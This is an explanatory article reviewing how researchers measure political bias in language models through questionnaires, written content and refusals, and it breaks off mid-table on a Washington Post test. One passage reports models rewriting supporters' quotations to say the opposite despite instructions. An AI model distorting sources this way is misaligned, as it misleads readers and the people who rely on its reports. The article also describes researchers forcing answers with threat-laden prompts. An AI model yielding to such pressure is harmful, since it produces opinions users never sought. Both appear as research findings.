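# Why Tests of Political Bias in Language Models Disagree: Stated Opinions, Written Content and Refusals

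## What does it mean to say that a language model is politically biased?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text a person gives it. Companies have built products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on these models, and many people now ask these products political questions. Calling a model politically biased means claiming that it favours one political side over another. Researchers look for this bias in the opinions a model states when questioned, in the slant of what it writes on request, and in which requests it declines. The same model can look partisan on one of these measures and balanced on another.

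Accusations that language models are politically biased have practical consequences. A Trump administration order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", seeks to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. But *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, acknowledges that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

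### Where political content enters a chat model

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes for political scientists the stages in which developers make a chat model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, and picks up language and facts in the process. It does not yet answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Instruction tuning turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it requests paired with good replies, then have people or other models rank several of its own replies to the same request, and train it to produce replies like those ranked highly. Finally, when the company builds the model into a product, it adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first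 message) and sometimes filters that block requests or alter answers.

Politics can enter at any of these points. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% of the documents used in later training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3, and the imbalance was greatest in the instruction-tuning data. The classification missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true gap may be wider. The stances in the data also correlated with those the models state, with an average correlation of 0.88 over eight policy issues. Eight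 issues is not many, and Ceron and colleagues note that a correlation does not establish that the data caused the models' stances.

Instruction tuning adds the judgment of the people who write the rules for a good answer and of the annotators who apply them. Anthropic, for instance, has trained Claude with the aim that nobody could tell from its replies whether it is conservative or liberal. A model can also learn to decline questions at this stage, if annotators keep ranking replies that avoid abortion above those that discuss it. A system prompt can have a similar effect without retraining, and Anthropic found that it makes a substantial difference to Claude's replies.

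These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the answer idiotic, and the next day a new version named low fertility instead. Brookings says fine-tuning most likely caused Grok's shift to the right, but Timoneda points out that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour. The observer's access also matters. A test of ChatGPT covers the model plus the instructions and filters around it, while a test through the API, the interface that lets programmers build a model into their own software, may include much less besides the model.

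### One invented model and two verdicts

Suppose a tester examines an American chat model on gun control alone. She first asks whether it agrees with ten statements, such as "The law should require a licence for every handgun". On eight of the ten, it takes the side Democrats usually take. Next she asks for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and an essay against them. The essays are equally long, and readers from both parties find them equally well argued. Last, she asks for a joke about Democrats and guns and a joke about Republicans and guns. The model writes the joke about Republicans but refuses to write the one about Democrats.

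Her ten statements are a small stated-opinion measure, which scores the positions a model takes when asked political questions directly. The essays are a generation measure, which scores the slant of text a model writes for a task. The jokes are a refusal measure, which compares how often a model declines matched requests about different groups, parties or viewpoints. Both the essays and the jokes use paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the political side they concern.

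People can agree on everything this model did and still disagree about whether it is biased. A critic can fairly call it biased because it sides with one party on most of a contested issue when asked directly, and because it wrote a joke about the other party but not about that one. A defender can reasonably reply that few people give a chatbot a questionnaire. They want help with a piece of writing, and this model helps a hunter and a gun-control campaigner equally well. The defender can add that the model gave its opinions only because the tester demanded them, and that it might have written both jokes on a second try, since a model's replies vary from one run to the next.

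Published definitions differ in similar ways. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) defines political bias as a consistent position on a left-right scale. The model would be biased under that definition if its eight answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded, whatever its essays were like. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as inconsistent treatment of the two sides. A strong opinion is not in itself a bias under this definition, just as a person who hates cats is not biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. The essays would therefore be evidence against bias, and the jokes would be evidence of it. OpenAI scores five kinds of bias, including political opinions that the model presents as its own, lopsided coverage, and refusals without a valid reason. By that standard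 the invented model would lose points for its opinions and probably for the missing joke, but not for the essays.

### Lean, one-sidedness and unequal treatment

Tests of political bias disagree partly because "bias" can refer to several properties, and a model can have one without the others. Lean is the average direction of a model's answers on a left-right or party scale. One-sidedness is the share of answers that present only one side, whichever side it is. Unequal treatment is a difference in how the model handles matched requests, such as writing a fuller essay for one side or refusing one request while answering its counterpart.

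One-sidedness and political lean are separate properties. If a model writes pure advocacy for whoever asks, every answer is one-sided, but over a balanced set of requests the average direction is zero and both camps are served equally well. A model that sets out both sides of every question but always closes with a mild preference for the left-wing policy leans left without being one-sided.

A model can treat two sides unequally without stating an opinion. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" on any religion and instead offered criticism of particular laws and movements. It answered the same request about Christianity with a list of ten kinds of harm. They chose this single pair as an illustration, and it depends on treating Islam as the left's counterpart to Christianity, which a reader may well reject. Still, a test that only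 asks a model to agree or disagree with statements would probably not have detected this difference.

Researchers disagree about whether the pure advocate has a fault. Faulborn and colleagues would not call it biased, because a model that argues for both sides cannot be reliably placed on an ideological scale. Phan and colleagues count it as a failure, because each answer taken alone pushes the reader towards whichever side the prompt invited. OpenAI counts selective coverage as bias unless the user asked for a single side. This rule seems closest to how people judge a human writer, who may draft a speech for a client without anyone concluding much about her politics, but it does not address how the speech affects its readers.

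### Why nobody can look up the neutral answer

If a model gives the wrong year for the Brady Act, the American law that introduced federal background checks on gun buyers, a grader can check the record and find 1993, but no record shows what a neutral opinion of the law would be. Anyone who scores a model for political bias therefore has to choose a reference point first, and the score depends heavily on that choice.

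Lean is often measured from the centre of an electorate, so it depends on which electorate is used. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a comparison between about 148,000 texts, written by six models on 107 political issues, and the positions of the Swedish parties in that autumn's campaign. Except for Grok, the models mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, which differs from the middle of American politics. A model that favours handgun licences leans left on an American scale but has no lean in a country where every party accepts licences. The centre also moves over time, so a model could acquire a lean without changing its answers.

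On questions of evidence, expert consensus looks like a better standard than the midpoint between parties. Timoneda separates contested topics such as abortion from settled ones such as climate change, where a model that took a position midway between the parties would misinform people. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn of "both-sidesism", which treats a less credible view as equal to a more credible one. But someone has to decide which topics are settled, and political camps disagree about this. The American order on "woke AI" lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its examples of ideological bias, while many social scientists treat both as ordinary subjects of research. A single topic can also involve questions of both evidence and value. Evidence can help answer whether background checks reduce shootings, but it can't settle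 how much inconvenience to lawful owners a given reduction is worth.

A standard of equal treatment for the two sides compares the model only with itself, but someone must still decide which requests match. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan, and gun control with Second Amendment rights. If one of two politicians had done much more wrong than the other, an honest critic would write more about him, and two criticisms of equal length and severity would distort the record.

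Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible in principle. Moderate views are also a political position, so a model that expresses them is still taking a side. Silence isn't neutral either, because it tends to favour whoever is already stronger. For example, a chatbot that won't discuss gun laws suits people who are content with the current ones. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and argued that nobody can achieve all three at once. A company might apply the same rule to every request and intend to favour nobody, but its chatbot could still help one party in elections.

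Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so developers can still approximate it, using techniques that have different drawbacks. Refusal is one of these techniques, but it becomes a bias itself when a model refuses only one side. OpenAI ran into the same limit in practice when even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero on its own scale of bias.

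### A score and a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including untested ones. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. People who call a model left-wing usually mean that it has a disposition, and they expect it to keep leaning left in untested tasks, such as writing a news summary or a lesson plan. A test score describes only the answers that one version of a model gave to one set of prompts under one set of conditions.

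Models with different dispositions can get the same score. The Political Compass, an online quiz that researchers often give to models, places people on an economic and a social axis. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that when very small models score near the centre, it is often because their answers barely depend on the content of the quiz's statements. If so, a model that consistently expresses centrist views and one that answers almost at random can both score near the centre.

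One model can also produce scores that point in different directions. Grok had moved clearly to the right since earlier testing when Brookings gave it the Political Compass, but a Pew Research Center quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio, used the API to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races. Its forced-choice prompt demanded one name and forbade hedging. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%. Those percentages leave out refusals, and GPT declined 313 times out of 1,437, according to 林 (2026) in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined the question in the initial test, and OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT.

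Evidence from ordinary accounts partly supports that objection. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races put election questions to ChatGPT in the last days before the vote. Some questions asked whom to vote for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare, and ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers to them. About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the exercise with 167 users and the questions in the past tense. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT then named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and that most of those 34 favoured Democrats. The figures are preliminary, but they show how much a score can depend on the week it is measured.

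The 97% figure fits two explanations. GPT may have a disposition to favour Democrats that appears only when the prompt takes away the option of declining. Dispositions can be conditional in this way (a glass breaks when someone drops it, but not when someone fills it), and Timoneda argues that the political behaviour of chatbots always depends on the topic and on what the system has inferred about the user. Alternatively, the demand for a name may have produced the pattern, which would then have no bearing on how the model would summarise a debate on childcare.

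The invented model raises the same question about what these tests measure. A tester who used only the ten statements would have called the model left-wing, and one who used only the essays would have called it balanced, even though both would have scored the responses correctly.

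## How are a model's stated political opinions measured?

The tester who gave a chat model ten statements about gun control used a small version of the procedure behind most published claims that language models lean left. Researchers choose a set of political statements, decide what counts as an answer, ask about each statement several times in different words, turn the answers into numbers and place the model on a scale. How they carry out each step can change the result.

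### Choosing the statements

The Political Compass, the quiz that Brookings gave to Grok, has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", on topics from the economy to sex. The respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian.

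Faulborn and colleagues object that the quiz's makers have published little about how they wrote the statements or who they tested them on. Some statements have little to do with politics (one is about astrology), and others are worded in a way that pushes respondents towards an answer. The researchers therefore took political items from the World Values Survey, which has been used for decades to study social attitudes. They scored economic and cultural items separately, because political scientists have found that two dimensions describe the American public's ideology better than one. They also gave the models the Compass statements for comparison, for a total of 89 statements.

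GPT-3.5 agreed with two of these statements, both about government assistance, even though agreement counts as right-wing on one and left-wing on the other. The right-wing statement, from the Compass, says that people who can work but refuse to should not expect support from society. The left-wing statement, from the World Values Survey, says that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how the statements are framed. But the two items may measure different opinions, since a person could consistently want a generous welfare state that excludes people who turn down work. Under either explanation, a test with only one of these items would misplace the model.

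Voting advice questionnaires avoid some of these problems. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat has 30 to 40 statements on current issues for each major election, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of models for the German public sector. Parties and voters answer the same statements, and the tool shows each voter a percentage match with each party. A researcher who gives the statements to a model can compare its answers with the parties' answers without deciding which ones are left-wing.

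Opinion surveys allow a similar comparison with voters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked each model 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and told it to pretend to be a US voter. They also had the models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases, which let them compare the models with politicians and judges.

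### Getting an answer

Models do not always pick one of the options. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Compass statements and the four possible answers without pressing them to choose. No model gave a valid answer more than 76% of the time, and three of the four GPT versions never gave one. Most of the invalid replies included a disclaimer that an AI has no personal opinions.

The usual remedy is forced choice, which makes the model pick one of a few given answers. Ten of the twelve earlier Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used it. Röttger's team also tried prompts with different degrees of force, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models stopped answering when the prompt included threats.

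Some of the reviewed studies presented forcing a model to choose an answer as a way to bring out its inherent bias. Röttger and colleagues argue instead that if a model would not take a side by default, the side it takes under pressure does not justify conclusions about the model. This seems right for claims about what users normally see, but a forced answer may still reflect how the model tends to answer when it has to choose, as GPT's choice of Democrats might.

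Researchers can instead let the model write freely and have a second program classify the reply as agreement, disagreement or neither. Faulborn and colleagues did this for all but one of their ways of asking. An off-the-shelf classifier performed poorly, so they trained it further on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand. They discarded every answer the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence, about a third of the data.

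A model can express different opinions in multiple-choice tests and in free text. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement changed in the other direction, so some of the multiple-choice agreement may have been a habit of agreeing. Among the economic statements, about two thirds of the changes were from a left-leaning answer to a right-leaning one.

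### Turning five answers into a score

Suppose a model answers five statements about economic policy.

| Statement | Agreement counts as | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should rise. | Left | Agree |
| Rich people should pay more tax. | Left | Agree |
| The state should own the railways. | Left | Neutral |
| Private firms run hospitals better than the state does. | Right | Disagree |
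| People who turn down a job should lose their benefits. | Right | Agree |

The formula of Faulborn and colleagues treats the left-wing and right-wing statements separately. For each group, it subtracts the share of statements the model disagrees with from the share it agrees with. The model agrees with two of the three left-wing statements and disagrees with none, which gives 0.67. It agrees with one right-wing statement and disagrees with the other, which gives 0. The final score is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two:

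(0 − 0.67) / 2 = −0.33

The scale runs from −1, for a model that always takes the left-wing side, to +1, for one that always takes the right-wing side. This model leans moderately left. A model that agreed with all five statements would score 1 on both groups and 0 overall, so a habit of agreeing does not count as a political lean.

Because the test is so short, the neutral answer greatly affects the score. Under a forced-choice prompt, the score would move to −0.5 if the model agreed about the railways and to −0.17 if it disagreed.

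The Wahl-O-Mat compares the same answers with a party's. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, reconstructed its formula from the website. Identical answers earn one point, a neutral answer paired with a yes or no earns half a point, and opposite answers earn nothing. If a left-wing party agrees with the first three statements and rejects the last two, the model earns 3.5 points out of 5, a match of 70%. Its match with a party holding the opposite views would be 30%.

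Exler and colleagues converted party matches into a single left-right score. They gave the five parties in the German parliament evenly spaced positions from −1 (Die Linke, on the left) to +1 (the AfD, on the right), then averaged these positions, giving more weight to the parties a model matched better. Every model they tested scored left of zero, and the larger models were further left. But the Greens, whom the researchers describe as centre-left, are third of the five and so have a position of 0, which means that agreeing with them adds nothing to a model's leftward score.

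Aldahoul and colleagues derived their scale from the voters' answers. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single line along which the voters differed most, then placed the models on it. That line accounted for 32% of the variation in the answers, so even the best single left-right scale leaves out most of what voters disagree about.

### Do the answers survive rewording?

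If a model has a political disposition, trivial changes in wording should not change its answers much. Röttger and colleagues tested this by asking for an opinion on each Compass statement in ten almost identical ways. When they told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The differences between wordings were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass in 2020. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Wording affected the direction of the lean much less than its size, as both models in this experiment stayed on the libertarian left under every wording.

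Faulborn and colleagues made rewording part of the measure. They presented each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version that reversed its political meaning. They combined each form with ten ways of asking, from a plain request for a response to a plea stressing that the answer was of the utmost importance. They ran the resulting 30 versions of each statement three times on each of 11 models, collecting 88,110 answers. Relying on a single version could be badly misleading. One Llama 2 model without instruction tuning looked moderately left-wing when they asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond".

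Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, tested individual answers more strictly. They took 239 statements from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries, then paraphrased them, negated them, reversed their meaning and swapped the order of the answer options. They drew 30 replies to every prompt and counted a model as holding an opinion only if its answers stayed consistent across all these changes. Larger models passed more often. On paraphrases, the best model was about as consistent as six students who answered a sample of the statements. When a statement was negated, all the models did much worse than the students and often failed to switch from agreement to disagreement.

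The opinions that passed were closer to those of left-wing parties overall, but the pattern differed by issue. The larger models supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. They also supported law-and-order policies, which right-wing parties usually promote, and had no clear position on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that these models have political biases on particular policies but no consistent political worldview. The researchers also found that right-wing parties rejected more of the statements than other parties did, so a hypothetical respondent who agreed with everything appeared closer to the left and centre. The models still leaned left when the researchers looked at agreements and disagreements separately.

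The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones seem steadier. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompt for 43 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. For the 33 models that answered at least half the questions under every wording, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was no lower when the prompt dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter. Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant", which overstates an agreement of 0.7, but the models' political lean clearly did not depend on one phrase.

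### Before and after instruction tuning

Questionnaires can also help show when in training a political lean appears. A base model has gone through pretraining but not instruction tuning. Faulborn and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, and also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The base models scored near zero, and the tuned versions scored further left in all three families. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left. No model was clearly right-wing, and none was extreme.

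Aldahoul and colleagues found the same shift with different questions and newer models. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B mostly scored near the political centre. After instruction tuning, all three scored close to the average voter who identifies as a strong Democrat.

However, as with very small models, a base model's score of zero may only mean that its answers barely depend on the questions. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model family for this reason. The base version of Mistral Nemo supported every policy when "Support" was listed first and opposed every policy when "Oppose" was listed first, so averaging over the two orders would have made it look perfectly balanced.

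Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found a way to get valid answers from base models. They used a voting advice questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had filled in. For each politician, they put 60 questions and that politician's yes-or-no answers into the prompt, then had the model predict the answer to one more question. They compared the average predicted probability of "yes" across all the politicians with the share who had said yes. If the model predicts 70% and 50% agreed, it has a bias of 20 points towards agreement.

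With the examples in the prompt, even base models were likely to answer "yes" or "no", which they rarely did otherwise. The examples also made the results less sensitive to wording. Across 50 paraphrases, the typical variation in the bias score of Llama 3.1 405B fell from about 30 points to 11.5, although GPT-3.5 improved only slightly. For the smaller models, random answers in the prompt worked almost as well as real ones, so probably much of the benefit comes from showing the model what an answer looks like.

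With this method, instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions and did not move the models consistently to the left. It did reverse some biases. Llama 3.1 70B overestimated the share of politicians who thought it best for a child if one parent stays at home by 21 points before tuning, and underestimated it by 26.5 points after. These results do not necessarily conflict with the leftward shift in the other two studies, because Haller and colleagues measured how well a model predicts other people's opinions. A model that gives left-wing answers of its own could still predict a conservative's answers accurately after seeing 60 of them.

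### Moderate averages and strong opinions

A voter can score near the centre of a political scale because she holds moderate opinions, has no real opinions, or holds strong opinions that cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that many models look moderate for the third reason. Mistral Large's answers, for instance, were liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, a split that its average score doesn't show.

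Their survey results only partly support this account. Every model stood on the Democratic side of the scale, and even Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the least liberal, was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Strong positions on the two sides hardly balanced when they scored each issue separately. About half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models were also about as consistent as strongly partisan voters. At the models' average level of consistency, roughly 82% of answers fall on one side, compared with 73% for the median voter.

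The models looked more moderate when they voted on bills and court cases. On the Supreme Court cases, the typical model sided with Democratic and Republican appointees almost equally often. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that it is rarely clear from the text of a bill or case which side is conservative. The even split may therefore come from votes that have little to do with ideology. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey questions.

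An average can hide variation between situations as well as between issues. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations, on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of them scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, near the middle of the scale, but its scores had a standard deviation of 31 points across the 20 scenarios. Its average therefore could not be distinguished from zero, and would have been a poor guide to its score in any one conversation.

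### The case for and against questionnaires

Questionnaires are cheap because a researcher can put 62 short statements to dozens of models without hiring anyone to grade essays. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Compass as a consistent and manageable way to compare many models, but acknowledges that it leaves out much of what a model might write in an open-ended answer. Surveys and voting advice questionnaires also come with answers from real people, so researchers can compare a model's score with those of actual voters or parties.

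Questionnaires can also rank models reasonably well. In tests by Faulborn and colleagues, the Political Compass exaggerated the lean of several models, but its ranking correlated with the ranking from World Values Survey items at 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones. A correlation of 0.6 here means that the two questionnaires put about four in five pairs of models in the same order.

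Papers from 2026 also report a general lean to the left. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that larger instruction-tuned models mostly landed on the libertarian left of the Compass. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports a left-of-centre lean across dozens of models and many countries, but questions whether it carries over to concrete referendums. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which had models support or oppose politicians' social media posts, most models favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans. GPT-5.6 also supported 42% of posts from the Russian opposition and only 4% of those from the ruling bloc, though many Western readers would hesitate to call that gap a left-right bias.

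The main objection to questionnaires is that few people give one to a chatbot. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers who worry about models' influence on users should test models in the ways people use them. Aldahoul and colleagues tried this by sending questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five other models. Three language models then judged these replies and ChatGPT's original ones. All six sets of replies leaned liberal on balance, as the survey results would suggest, but the judges classified between 64% and 81% of the replies as neutral. These percentages are rough because the judges often disagreed. A questionnaire that demands "Support" or "Oppose" would have revealed little about how often the models stayed neutral.

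Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend local claims, which apply only to the setting of the test. One such claim would be that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, pretending to be an American voter, answered 46 survey questions much as a weak Democrat would.

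## How is political slant measured in what a model writes?

Generation measures score text of the kind people ask chatbots to write, such as a speech about rent control. Researchers collect requests, have a model carry them out, and have people or another language model decide which side each text favours. The last step causes most of the difficulty, because an essay has no "agree" answer to count, as a questionnaire does.

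### Requests from real conversations

The largest collection of such requests is *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), built partly by researchers who had criticised the Political Compass. They began with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. Automatic filters left about 32,100 English messages on political matters. The researchers grouped these by subject and drew 212 issues from the groups, including capitalism, the Yugoslav Wars and the regulation of cryptocurrency. About 8,700 of the messages asked for help with writing. Annotators turned these into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting words that took a side. They kept the original spelling and style, so the 3,916 templates include requests for a "poeem" and "a very bad and chaotic rap".

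Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Any version can go into any template, which gives about 2.49 million possible prompts. For their tests, the researchers used 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts, and collected five texts per prompt from each of eight models. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o-mini and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2.

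An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, then labelled each text as only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal. "Mostly" covers texts that overwhelmingly take one side but briefly mention the other. Under the neutral version, a model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts get the same label across a thousand differently worded requests, so one oddly worded request can't create a stance.

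GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 and took a side on the other 111. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, because 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. The model usually stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it tended to write only praise for gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

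The names of the issues may explain part of this. "Helping the homeless", another issue on which GPT-4o-mini was strongly positive, already sounds like a good cause. "Public spending on homelessness" might have produced more mixed essays. The templates come from real users and vary widely, but each issue has only one neutral name.

The positive and negative versions test whether a model will argue the side a user asks for. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote positively on 167 issues and negatively on 197. But on 77 issues its positive texts usually included something negative, and on 86 issues its negative texts usually included something positive. The more often it wrote pure praise of an issue by default, the less often it wrote pure criticism on request (a correlation of −0.65). Two users who want opposite speeches on carbon emissions may therefore get speeches of unequal force,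 even though the model refuses neither.

### From issues to parties

A stance on an issue is evidence of a party lean only when compared with what the parties' supporters think. Röttger and colleagues could make this comparison for 20 issues, using votes by self-identified Democrats and Republicans on the website iSideWith. For each group of voters, they subtracted the share who opposed a policy from the share who supported it. If 94% support it and 6% oppose it, the score is +0.88. They scored each model the same way, using the shares of its texts that were for and against each policy.

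On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters. On half the issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. For example, Democrats on the website split almost evenly over the death penalty, scoring −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5.

The comparison can mislead because a group of voters scores zero when it is evenly divided, but a model also scores zero if it writes a neutral text every time. A model that always stayed neutral on the death penalty would therefore score like Democratic voters. The website's users are also volunteers, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. The gap between 0.3 and 0.8 is wide enough that the direction is probably right, but the exact distances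 are less reliable.

The eight models wrote very similarly on most issues. They differed most clearly on issues concerning China. Qwen, the only model in the test from a Chinese developer, usually wrote positively about China's political system, while the others tended to be more negative.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, examined this difference in English and Chinese. They drew 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from roughly 13,400 news articles, then put the three versions of each issue into 100 IssueBench templates in both languages. They gave the resulting 36,000 prompts to each of four models, two American and two Chinese. On issues about China, 10.9% of DeepSeek-V3's texts in English contained only praise, compared with 30.2% in Chinese. For Llama 3.3, an American model, the share rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. On issues about the United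 States, the share of DeepSeek's texts that were negative rose from 19% to 30% when the request was in Chinese.

Across all 60 issues, the language of the request mattered slightly more than the developer's country. A score from English prompts may therefore be a poor guide to what a Chinese-speaking user reads. The issues about each country came from the other country's news outlets, so the selection may have favoured sensitive topics such as Taiwan and the treatment of Uyghurs.

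### Content and framing

A label such as "mostly positive" does not record how a text presents its subject. One reporter could write that a city "will require landlords to hold a licence" and another that it "will force landlords to beg for permission". Both describe the same policy, but readers would get different impressions of it.

In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to score the substance of a model's writing separately from the positive or negative tone of its wording. They scored what 11 open models wrote about subjects such as reproductive rights and climate change, and kept the two scores separate so that they could tell where a slant came from.

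Framing also includes the choice and treatment of sources. *Fair or Framed?* examines 10,850 news articles written by seven models on 31 topics. The articles leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the supplied opinions were balanced. All the models also changed some supporters' statements to express the opposite view, despite explicit instructions not to distort them. This happened in 33% to 38% of the quotations. Such an article could seem balanced if one only counted the quotations for each side.

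### Ratings by readers of both parties

Researchers can also ask readers which side a text favours. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. They showed Americans two answers at a time, without naming the models, and asked them to compare the answers' partisan slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations.

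Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and models from xAI, the maker of Grok, had the second strongest. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

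For example, readers rated one answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. The answer argued for abolishing the death penalty because the punishment gives people no second chance and because human life is valuable even when someone has done something terrible. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

The strength of this design is that readers from both parties saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, they might have been calling anything short of their own view left-wing. But readers can judge only what they notice, and a reader who doesn't know the best argument for the other side is unlikely to notice its absence. Wording may also affect their judgment. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers saw less bias in the answers, which contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". The improvement may come partly from a fairer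 selection of arguments and partly from readers responding to words that sound fair.

### The *Washington Post* test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* ran a smaller test based on earlier work by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers. *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, describes the procedure. The *Post* turned off personalisation, asked the models political questions and requested 30-word answers. Journalists then labelled each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Topics included the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy, public health insurance and *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that lets companies and unions spend freely on political campaigns if they act independently of the candidates.

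The published percentages imply that the test had 30 questions, since GPT-5.5's one exclusively right-leaning answer made up about 3% of its total. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication of the test, also mentions 180 of the *Post*'s labels, which fits six models with 30 answers each.

Business Today gives the full percentage breakdown for four of the six models, and the table converts it into numbers of answers. Lean is the difference between the left-only and right-only shares, in percentage points, and one-sidedness is their sum.

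| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Lean | One-sidedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 77 points left | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 17 | 0 | 43 points left | 43% |
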